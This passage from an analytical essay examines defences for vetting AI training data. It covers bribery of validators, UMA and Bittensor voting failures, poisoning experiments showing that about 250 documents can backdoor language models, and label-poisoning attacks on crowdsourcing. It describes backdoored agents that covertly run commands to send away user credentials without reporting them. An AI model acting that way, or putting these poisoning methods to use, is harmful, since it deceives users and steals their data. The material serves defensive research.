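An attacker can also push voters from the truthful equilibrium to the false one, possibly for nothing. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, describes a method that Andrew Miller devised. The attacker promises to compensate anyone who votes for the lie and loses, paying them the ordinary reward P plus a little extra, ε. Suppose that the reward is $1, the extra is one cent, and the document is poisoned:

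| Most other validators | You reject | You approve, without the bribe | You approve, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| reject | $1 | $0 | $1.01 |
| approve | $0 | $1 | $1 |

With the bribe, approving pays a validator more than rejecting unless the other votes are evenly split. In a committee of seven, if the other six split three to three, the validator's vote decides the majority and earns $1 either way. If everyone votes for the higher payment, the majority accepts the document and the attacker never has to pay the bribe. Validators do not have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the attacker bears the risk of failure.

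The attacker also risks little money, at most about $760 for 250 documents. The attacker pays only if the majority rejects a document, so at most three members of a committee of seven can collect. The validators must believe the promise, so the attacker can place the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out automatically.

The argument assumes that voters care only about these payments. Buterin pointed out that Bitcoin has the same weakness. At the time, miners, who add blocks to Bitcoin's ledger, received 25 bitcoins per block if their version of the ledger won, so an attacker could promise 25.01 to those who backed a losing version. Yet Bitcoin had survived, and Buterin suggested that people might be altruistic enough to leave attackers unsure of success. Hospital employees who would lose their jobs for taking a bribe are presumably harder to tempt than anonymous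 account holders.

### What might make bribery harder

Larger deposits raise the sum an attacker must promise. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a scheme in which voters on the losing side forfeit more when the vote is closer, up to their whole deposit if it is nearly even. With $1,000 deposits, the attacker would have to offer each voter a little over $1,001, or about $750,000 in all for 250 documents under review at once. But a successful attack would still cost the attacker nothing. *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (Buterin, 2015) concludes that, in general, such systems can withstand attackers up to a certain size but remain exploitable by larger ones.

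Appeals can put those deposits at risk for longer. If a larger panel can overturn a committee's decision and take its members' deposits, a briber has to worry about the panel as well. Buterin considered a version in which each round of voting decides who deserved a reward in the previous round. If an attacker pays to corrupt one distant round, voters in all the earlier rounds expect this and have a reason to cooperate. Corrupting thousands of rounds therefore costs little more than corrupting one. Appeals also don't help against poison that every honest reader misses, because nobody will file one.

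Voters might try to exploit the attacker instead. They could agree that 51% will reject the document and 49% will approve it, so that the correct verdict wins and nearly half of them collect the bribe. Buterin found that this agreement would fail, because each voter assigned to reject would earn more by approving. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that even the basic scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribes. For example, a defender could make the opposite promise, to compensate those who reject the document and lose. Voters would then want to be in the minority, which would tend to split the vote evenly and make both sides pay.

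Hidden random assignment prevents a briber from approaching a committee's members before they vote, but it does not stop a public offer to pay anyone who can later show that they approved a particular document. Sealed ballots don't stop such an offer either if the network opens them after voting. To prevent this kind of bribery, the network would have to keep votes secret permanently and make it impossible for members to prove how they voted. That would also make it harder to punish bad validators or trace who approved a poisoned document.

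Another approach, peer prediction, pays each validator according to how well their report predicts another validator's, rather than for joining the majority. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) describes two forms. The simpler one requires knowing in advance how validators' impressions of the same work are statistically related. The other gives validators several tasks, rewards them when their reports on a shared task match, and subtracts a penalty if their reports on different tasks also match.

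Suppose that half of all documents are bad, agreement scores one point, and two careful validators judge perfectly. They agree on every shared document and on half of the pairs of different documents. The score subtracts the second rate from the first, so they earn an average of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points. Two validators who approve everything unread earn 1 − 1 = 0. The scoring therefore discourages laziness well when bad documents are common. If only one in a thousand is bad, the careful pair will agree on 99.8% of pairs of different documents by chance, and their average will fall to 0.002 points. To restore the reward for careful work, the network would have to pay about 250 times as much per point or mix in many documents that it knows to be bad.

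Colluders can score much higher than the careful pair by agreeing to judge documents on an irrelevant feature. If they approve documents with an even number of words and reject the rest, they will agree on all the shared documents and only about half of the others, and earn 0.5 points whether bad documents are common or rare. Peer prediction also rewards honest validators for approving a document whose poison they can't detect, since their colleagues will approve it too.

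Opentensor, the organisation behind the Bittensor network, also suggests occasionally giving validators test tasks with known answers. If one task in a hundred is a test, the penalty for failing has to be about a hundred times the gain from one dishonest answer to deter cheating. Such tests should catch validators who approve everything, but not colluders who know which documents belong to the attacker, since they can judge everything else carefully, including the tests.

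### A disputed vote at UMA

UMA, a blockchain service that settles disputes for the betting site Polymarket, already pays token holders to vote on what is true. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) describe the procedure in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* Someone proposes the outcome of a bet and posts a bond, and the proposal stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period. If the dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote, and those with more tokens get more votes. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that about 1.5% of proposals are disputed. Voters submit sealed votes, and those who choose the wrong answer lose some of their tokens. The designers intended that buying enough tokens to corrupt a vote would cost more than anyone could gain from it.

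In March 2025, people could bet in a $7 million Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April. According to CoinDesk (2025), the implied probability rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although the two sides had not announced an official agreement, and the market then resolved as "yes". Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* blamed a large token holder who cast many "yes" votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations, but gave no refunds.

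A pseudonymous Polymarket user, Tenadome, rejected this explanation. *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes Tenadome as saying that the deciding voters were the same large holders who vote in every dispute, that they did not bet on Polymarket, and that they ignored a clarification of the rules to collect their rewards and avoid penalties. Neither account is proven. In the first, someone used bought votes to override the facts. If Tenadome is right, voters reached a wrong answer without a plot, because the scheme paid them to agree with one another.

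A few holders could decide UMA votes. SoK reported in late 2025 that the five largest accounts controlled 45.6% of votes and the largest 13 controlled over 65%, enough to pass a decision. By June 2026, nine holders controlled half the voting power (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*).

Many voters had also bet on the answer. Barron's (2026) reviewed a random sample of 50 disputed predictions and found that 36 of the votes included people with active bets on the question, who always voted for the side they had bet on. This doesn't prove that the bets determined the votes, since someone who believes in an answer would both bet on it and vote for it. The Defiant reports that a Wall Street Journal investigation found a much lower rate, with a financially interested voter in roughly one dispute in five. Even that rate would be a serious conflict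 of interest on a committee vetting data.

Sealed voting did not stop voters from revealing their intentions. Barron's reported that the price in one market seemed to move because someone with about 10% of the vote announced a "yes" on the chat service Discord. Anyone hoping to vote with the majority could then use the announcement as a guide.

Most votes may still reach a reasonable result. Wen and colleagues had AI models settle 259 disputed markets using only information from before the vote, and the best model's answers matched UMA's in 89.6% of them. A match does not show that either answer was right, and some questions had no clear answer, such as whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy's dark jacket at a NATO summit was a suit. Even if most votes are sound, an attacker who wants to win a particular vote needs to corrupt only that one.

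UMA's accept-unless-challenged rule would make vetting documents little work, since committees would meet only for the few that someone disputed. But it would also admit any poison that nobody noticed during the challenge period. Comparing the cost of corruption with the profit would also be harder, because the size of a bet is public but the value of a backdoor in someone else's model is not.

### Copied scores in Bittensor

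Bittensor is a network that pays people called miners for AI work and others called validators for scoring it. As of March 2026 it had 128 active divisions, called subnets, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026). Their tasks include collecting web data and generating text and images. Each subnet's miners share 41% of its new tokens, its validators share another 41%, and its owner gets the remaining 18%.

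Many of these tasks have no answer key, so Bittensor rewards validators for staying close to the consensus. It takes the stake-weighted median of their scores for each miner and lowers any higher scores to it. This limits the influence of a minority that inflates the scores of a friend's work. But all the scores were public, so validators could earn the reward by copying each other's.

Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, a page of the network's official documentation, describes how large copiers improved on plain imitation by waiting for other validators to publish their scores, then submitting the weighted median. These copiers almost never disagreed with the consensus, as honest validators sometimes do, so they earned more per token than any single honest validator could. In the worst case, according to the page, a few honest validators would do nearly all the evaluation. A subnet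 might then appear to have dozens of independent opinions when it had only a few.

To prevent copying, Bittensor temporarily encrypts the scores, so copiers can see only old ones. The official page says this feature makes copying "impossible", but it also says that nothing can prevent copying if the miners' ranking barely changes, because the old scores are then still accurate.

Opentensor's own simulation gave weaker results than the word "impossible" suggests. It added an artificial copier with 5% of the stake to historical data from 30 subnets, and tried delays of up to about a day. A long enough delay pushed the copier's return below the median validator's on 20 subnets, but not on the other ten. Copying would still have been worthwhile on all 30, because the copier would never have earned more by lending its tokens to another validator that charged an 18% fee. The simulation dates from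 2024, and Bittensor has changed the system since, so present returns may be different.

If a network asked validators to score data suppliers, validators could copy old scores instead of checking the data. A supplier's reputation changes slowly, so last week's score would usually be close enough. Scoring each new document separately would make old scores useless to copy, but the network would also have to hide the current votes. Validators could still approve everything without reading it.

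Bittensor also shows how concentrated voting by stake can become. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) analysed records of 121,567 accounts on all 64 subnets active between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of accounts held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of accounts held a majority of the stake. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, which also builds decentralised AI systems, but their data come from public records. A major change to Bittensor's rules in February 2025 may have altered the distribution.

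One paper on Bittensor proposes capping the stake that counts for any one account at the 88th percentile, and calculates that a coalition would then need more accounts to reach a majority. But a rich holder could get around the cap by dividing tokens among many accounts. Bittensor would then need to tell whether those accounts belonged to one person, which is the problem that counting stake was supposed to avoid.

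Lui and Sun also found that a validator's reward correlated more strongly with its stake (about 0.80 to 0.95 in most subnets) than with its performance (about 0.5). The performance score measured only how closely a validator agreed with the median, so a validator who correctly spotted bad work that everyone else had missed would have scored lower.

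## Training experiments on how little poison is enough

The calculations so far have assumed that an attacker needs 250 accepted documents, a number that comes from an experiment on one type of backdoor. Earlier researchers had expressed the amount of poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look much safer. An attacker who needs 0.1% of a trillion tokens has to supply a billion tokens, about as many as in ten thousand novels.

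### The percentage experiments

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) was the first study to test whether poisoning a language model during pretraining still affects it after the later training that turns it into a chatbot. The models had between about 600 million and 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, and then on clean examples of helpful and safe answers.

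Zhang and colleagues tried four attacks. In the first, a trigger made the model produce gibberish, and it still worked on up to 100% of prompts after all the later training. In the second, a trigger made models repeat their instructions, which may contain private information. The third had no trigger and shifted the models' answers to comparisons, such as which of two printer brands is better or which of two rivers is longer. The fourth was meant to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, but it had no consistent effect after safety training.

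The experiment tested lower contamination rates only for the gibberish attack, which clearly worked at 0.001%, or about a million tokens, but not at 0.0001%. Every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the contamination rate and the amount of poison always changed together, and the results could not show which of them mattered.

### 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their proportion by keeping the number fixed while changing the amount of clean data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common estimate of the ratio that uses computing power most efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They tested each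 of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and ran every combination three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was again the gibberish attack. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its outputs. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting each token was, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely ones. Random text has a much higher perplexity than coherent text. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably worse.

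The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 or 500, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack therefore still worked on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its data was more than twenty times smaller.

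The 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models were about as vulnerable when they trained on twice the usual amount of data as when they trained on half, so a fourfold increase in clean data made little difference for a model of fixed size. Keeping the size fixed matters because larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which could have offset the dilution from their additional clean data.

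The minimum number of documents for this attack is somewhere above 100, and 250 is only the next number the researchers tried. They tested these models right after pretraining, before any training to turn them into assistants.

### Different numbers for different backdoors

To see whether the result depended on gibberish, Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a version its developers had saved halfway through pretraining, and mixed clean and poisoned data in various proportions. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, though the attack needed more of them when many were in the same batch (the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment). The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain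 number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

A further experiment started from versions of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches, and trained each on batches made up entirely of poison. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches, or about 4,100 examples, so four times as much earlier clean training gave no protection. The 4,100 figure is far more than 250, but the two are not directly comparable because tightly packed poison is less efficient and the behaviour is different.

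The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests was similarly insensitive to a hundredfold increase in clean data. Training settings mattered more than dataset size: with 1,000 examples in total, changing the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example alters the model, moved the number of poisoned examples needed for GPT-3.5 from 20 to 90.

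The number of poisoned examples needed may still grow slightly with the dataset. Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to their fine-tuning results in which this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. Under their formula for GPT-3.5, a dataset 100 times larger requires about five more poisoned examples. They caution that many other formulas would fit nearly as well.

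In the replication *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (September 2026) used a more complicated behaviour. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to act as an agent, which carries out tasks by running commands. When the trigger was present, the poisoned agent also ran a command that sent away the user's credentials, and it didn't mention this in its reply. Across 161 training runs, the researchers varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

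No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when poison made up almost half of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, but showed no steady trend with the share of poison. Near the threshold, the outcome depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same data but different random seeds had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The experiment supports a threshold based on the number of poisoned examples, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, a much narrower range than Souly and colleagues covered.

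The proportion of poisoned examples still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor ran the harmful command on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only seven of 27 stayed within that limit. A developer who fine-tunes on a small, heavily poisoned dataset might therefore notice the harmful behavior in ordinary testing. An attacker who poisons a web crawl doesn't have this problem, since clean documents vastly outnumber the poisoned ones.

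### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data makes a model forget the poison to some extent. When they poisoned Pythia near the end of its pretraining and then continued with clean data, the backdoor faded slowly, and more slowly as training went on. In other runs, the speed depended on how they had mixed the poison into the data, even though every mixture had initially produced an attack success rate of nearly 100%. When they fine-tuned Llama on poisoned data and then on 100,000 clean examples, the success rate fell close to zero.

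Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. As a stand-in for safety training, Souly and colleagues taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30% for GPT-3.5, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero for Pythia. This is encouraging if the developer knows what to train against. Safety training covers harmful requests, which may be why Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for such requests did not survive it. Their gibberish backdoor did survive, and developers have no particular reason to teach a model not to produce gibberish after an unknown phrase.

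In these experiments, no large model poisoned with only 250 documents went through a full course of later training. The nearest evidence is Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack, which survived later training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%. That attack used about a million poisoned tokens, two to three times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. It therefore seems likely that a few hundred to a few thousand documents could leave this simple backdoor in a finished chatbot.

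### Backdoors in agents trained from scratch

Harmful commands are more worrying than gibberish, but planting them through pretraining appears to take far more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They then trained each model further on clean data to make it an agent, in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice.

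The experiments used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was a type of ordinary file path that a user's own request might contain. The main measure was the share of prompts on which the agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts. This suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it gives much higher figures than the success rate for a single attempt. The table shows both rates after the final stage of training, averaged over three runs, for poison that made up 0.1% of tokens, or about 500,000 documents.

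| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 | Rare trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The clean training did little to remove the backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% at the end of training. These results are for poisoned documents that described the connection between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the documents imitated conversations with an agent, the same model reached only 3.2%. A filter that looks for fake conversations would miss the more dangerous version.

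With fewer documents, the attack nearly disappeared. The next table gives the share of prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Each figure comes from only one training run.

| Model size (parameters) | Trigger | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | rare | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 billion | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
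| 1.7 billion | rare | 0.0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | not tested |
| 4 billion | rare | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion | ordinary | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |

Hu and colleagues stress that the backdoor persisted in the largest model with only 2,500 documents, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. But 1.4% over 32 attempts corresponds to 0.07% per attempt, or about one in 1,400. That rate might be enough for someone attacking a product with millions of users, though it is far below the near-certain effect that Souly and colleagues got from 250 documents.

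The two papers' results are compatible. Producing gibberish after a trigger is much simpler than issuing a particular command in the middle of an unrelated task. Souly and colleagues also tested their models straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested finished agents. Hu and colleagues' documents were shorter, at about 200 tokens each compared with 1,680, but length explains little of the difference, because 2,500 of the short documents had almost no effect even though they contain slightly more text than 250 of the long ones.

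The zeros also do not refute the idea that the count matters more than the rate. Testing that idea requires changing only the amount of clean data while keeping the model and the number of poisoned documents the same, which Hu and colleagues did not do. Their results are also too noisy to locate a threshold. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents in a dataset of 40 billion tokens, but a model of the same size reached between 0.3% and 9.4% in three runs with ten times as many poisoned documents and a higher contamination rate.

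Hu and colleagues conclude from the first table that larger models are more vulnerable, and they expect the threat to be at least as severe in the much larger models that companies release. The trend is clear at 0.1%, but it covers only three fairly small model sizes and doesn't hold in the runs with 50,000 documents.

### False claims and general damage

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, tested whether poisoning could make a model repeat health misinformation. In the vaccine result quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles, which cost $5 to generate, and harmful content in the model's answers increased by 4.8%. Standard medical tests did not reveal the damage.

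Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7% of answers were harmful at that rate, and that at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, more than 10% contained wrong information. These totals presumably include errors that an unpoisoned model would also make, so they are not attack success rates. The researchers proposed checking a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships, which could catch some false claims even if nobody had found the articles behind them.

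They also estimated that a similar attack on a version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would require 40,000 articles. This is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much data, so the estimate assumes that success depends on the contamination rate. If it depends on the number of poisoned articles instead, 2,000 might be enough. There is reason to doubt that, because a larger dataset will usually contain more accurate statements about vaccines, which contradict the poisoned articles. Clean text does not contradict a backdoor in the same way, because it hardly ever contains the trigger. According to Kowatek, the researchers' training data contained, on average, well over 200,000 mentions of each of 60 medical topics.

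Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, which is mainly about poison in public web comments. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred answers that favoured the chosen company. They set the poison as a percentage of tokens, but each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the percentages can be converted to counts.

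The number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift in a model's preference for Boeing much better than the poisoning rate does. At a rate of 0.01%, the 65-million-parameter model was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model was trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points. At ten times these rates, the counts were about 2.6 and 2.8 million, and the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. However, the models also differ in size, and ordinary web text probably contradicts a preference for Boeing less often than it contradicts a false claim about vaccines.

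Fine-tuning on clean conversations removed most of the shift in Graf and colleagues' models, especially the larger ones. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. But Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor survived better in larger models, so model size evidently doesn't have the same effect on every kind of poison.

Dilution works better against an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger share of the training data than the backdoor researchers did and measured the increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

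relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a

Here ε is the contamination rate by tokens, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a were 1, a developer who diluted the same poison with ten times as much clean data would cut the damage to about a tenth. Both constants changed with model size and training length. Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions a would be 2, so halving the rate would cut the damage to a quarter. Their measured values of a were not whole numbers. They think this may be because language contains rare examples that strongly influence what a model learns.

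### What a 99% filter achieves

Suppose that validators remove 99% of poisoned documents, no matter which ones the attacker submits. If the attack needs 250 documents to get through, the attacker must submit 25,000 on average instead of 250. This is an improvement, but 100 accounts that each submit ten documents a day could still submit that many in 25 days. A larger dataset would probably just give the attacker more places to submit.

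The same filter is far more effective against a backdoor that needs more poison. If an attack needs 50,000 documents, the attacker has to submit 5 million, which would take the same 100 accounts nearly 14 years. Hu and colleagues' most successful attack used 500,000 documents, which would require 50 million submissions. Every earlier calculation based on 250 documents changes in the same proportion.

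Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly all poison to be useful, but their results for the rare trigger don't quite support this. A filter that caught 99% of the poison would have left about 5,000 of the 500,000 documents, and the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was only around 1% with either 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents. The ordinary trigger is more dangerous, and nobody knows how much filtering would stop it, because Hu and colleagues did not test it with any number of documents between 2,500 and 500,000.

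There is good evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data for simple backdoors. These backdoors make a model produce gibberish, switch language or, in fine-tuning, comply with harmful requests or add a fixed command. The evidence is weaker for preferences, and there is none for false medical claims. Hu and colleagues point out that researchers have not shown whether pretraining poison can plant lasting behaviour that adapts to the situation, such as adding a different subtle flaw to each program that a coding agent edits. It is also unclear what happens when developers finish pretraining with carefully selected data, as many now do. None of these pretraining experiments used a model with more than 13 billion parameters.

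A developer therefore cannot set one safe limit on the number of poisoned documents. Keeping the number below 100 would have stopped the gibberish attack, but if an attacker submitted a million poisoned documents, validators would need to remove 99.99% of them. Even a filter that strict would not stop a kind of document it always misses.

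## Experiments with majority votes on labels

Crowdsourced labelling has the longest record of filtering data by vote. On platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, a requester pays strangers to label pictures or sentences. Any one of them may be careless, so the requester gives each item to several workers and combines their answers. Majority voting takes the most common label and counts every worker equally. Many other methods estimate how reliable each worker is and give the more reliable ones more influence. This works well against a clumsy attacker, but a patient one can label accurately until they have gained influence, then submit false labels.

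### Weighting workers by reliability

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known of these methods in 1979. It doesn't require any known true labels. Suppose every item has a true label of 1 or 0. For each worker k, the method estimates α_k, the probability that the worker answers 1 when the truth is 1, and β_k, the probability that the worker answers 0 when the truth is 0. It also estimates p, the share of items whose true label is 1. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) presents the calculation as two alternating steps.

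The first step estimates the labels. For each item, the computer multiplies together one factor per worker:

A = p × (α_k for each worker who answered 1) × (1 − α_k for each who answered 0)

B = (1 − p) × (β_k for each worker who answered 0) × (1 − β_k for each who answered 1)

probability that the true label is 1 = A / (A + B)

The second step estimates reliability from those probabilities. α_k is the sum of the probabilities for the items that worker k labelled 1, divided by the sum for all the items that worker k labelled. β_k is calculated in the same way from the probabilities that the label is 0, and p is the average probability over all items. Majority votes can supply the first set of labels. The two steps repeat until the values stabilize, and each item then gets the label with a probability above one half.

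### One dishonest worker, two strategies

Suppose three workers label the same 20 photographs as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Two workers are honest, and each mislabels four photographs, with no overlap between their errors. The third works for an attacker. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume each worker has a single reliability figure and both labels are equally common.

If the attacker's worker lies about every photograph, majority voting mislabels eight of the 20. The two honest workers agree on the other 12 and outvote the liar, but on these eight one of them is mistaken and the liar sides with that one. Reliability weighting starts from the same majority labels, which each honest worker matches on 16 photographs and the liar on only eight. Because the liar matches just 40% of the labels, the liar's vote becomes weak evidence for the opposite label. On the eight disputed photographs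 the honest votes cancel out, and this evidence settles all of them correctly.

A disguised worker labels 19 photographs truthfully and lies only about one stop sign, which both honest workers label correctly. Majority voting now labels all 20 photographs correctly. Under reliability weighting, the disguised worker has matched the majority on 19 of the 20 photographs, so they count as 19 times as likely to be right as wrong. The honest workers, whose reliability is 80%, each count as four times as likely to be right as wrong, or 16 times when they agree. The false label therefore wins by 19 to 16. The next round treats it as the more likely label, which raises the disguised worker's reliability, lowers the honest workers' reliability, and makes the error harder to overturn.

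| Strategy of the dishonest worker | Wrong labels, majority voting | Wrong labels, reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Lies about all 20 photographs | 8 | 0 |
| Lies about one photograph | 0 | 1 |

More accurate honest workers would help only for a while. If they were right 90% of the time, their combined odds would be 81 to 1, and the attack would fail. But a worker who lied once in 200 photographs would have odds of 199 to 1, and the attack would succeed again.

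### Eight methods under attack

In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tested majority voting, Dawid-Skene and six other methods on two real datasets. In one, 176 workers had judged whether 8,315 pairs of descriptions referred to the same product, with three answers per pair. In the other, 85 workers had judged whether 1,000 tweets about companies were positive, with 20 answers per tweet. The honest workers were right about 80% of the time in both. The researchers then added simulated malicious workers, who made up 10% to 60% of all workers.

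When the malicious workers always gave the wrong answer, the accuracy of majority voting fell steadily as their share rose from zero. Dawid-Skene and similar statistical methods held up better against a few attackers, but their accuracy fell to zero once attackers made up more than 40% to 50% of workers. This is expected because, when attackers set the consensus, honest workers look unreliable and the methods treat their votes as evidence against the correct answer.

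Tahmasebian and colleagues compared the methods over the whole range from no attackers to 50% by measuring the area under each method's accuracy curve. On the product pairs, Dawid-Skene scored 42.9 and majority voting 34.8. On the tweets, Dawid-Skene scored 34.0 and majority voting 32.9, and no method was clearly best. The scores are informative only for comparing methods within a dataset, because some areas for the range up to 30% attackers are larger than perfect accuracy should allow.

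The ranking changed when the malicious workers lied about only a fifth of the product pairs, or a tenth of the tweets, and told the truth about the rest. Dawid-Skene was then among the worst methods at labelling the targeted items, though its overall accuracy stayed high. The methods' overall accuracy generally rose as more attackers joined, because the attackers labelled the other items correctly. A requester who checked only overall accuracy would have thought the new workers were helping. The most robust method against these attacks was a neural network that infers labels from the whole pattern of answers without explicitly rating workers.

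The researchers also simulated attackers who knew the method and every honest answer, and who used optimisation to choose their own answers. Accuracy then fell to zero with far fewer malicious workers, whichever method the requester used. But when there were few attackers and they cared about only a small set of items, lying about those items and telling the truth elsewhere worked better than the optimised attack. This is a problem for vetting training data, because someone who wants to insert 250 documents into a huge collection has this kind of narrow goal and needs no inside knowledge to pursue it.

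Reliability weighting also has little to measure when poison is rare. If one document in a thousand is poisoned, a reviewer who has read 200 has an 82% chance of never having seen a poisoned one. Their record would show how often they approve good documents, but it would provide almost no evidence of whether they reject bad ones.

### What a handful of attackers can do

In the experiments by Miao and colleagues, the attacker again knew all the honest answers, and had disguised workers agree with the crowd where it was nearly unanimous and lie where it was divided. In one dataset, 64 workers judged whether smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight answers per photograph. When disguised workers made up 27% of the total, they changed nearly half of the labels, while workers who lied every time changed very few. Two disguised workers, 3% of the total, changed more than 10% of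 the labels. On the tweets with 20 answers each, the same attack never changed more than about 2% of labels, even at 27%. The researchers compared labels before and after the attack, not with the correct answers, so some of the changes may have corrected mistakes.

A smaller test gave a similar result for a different weighting method. In *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) had 30 smartphone users answer up to 19 trivia questions, and then added fake users. To change a fifth of the final answers, the attacker needed fewer than 12% of users to be fake if the fake users were disguised, and about 21% if they always chose the second most popular answer.

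An attacker may not know how the requester combines the votes. Chen, Yang and colleagues, in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023), studied attackers who prepare against one method and hope the attack also works on another. They added five fake workers to each of four datasets and let them choose which items to label. The last four columns of the table give the share of previously correct labels that each attack made wrong.

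| Task | Fake share of workers | Fake share of labels | Planned for majority voting, used on majority voting | Planned for majority voting, used on Dawid-Skene | Planned for Dawid-Skene, used on majority voting | Planned for Dawid-Skene, used on Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 6.2% | 20% | 38% | 0% | 22% | 27% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 3.0% | 20% | 26% | 0% | 19% | 31% |
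| Opinions of companies | 5.6% | 11% | 11% | 0% | 9% | 14% |
| Matching products | 2.8% | 45% | 54% | 6% | 47% | 93% |

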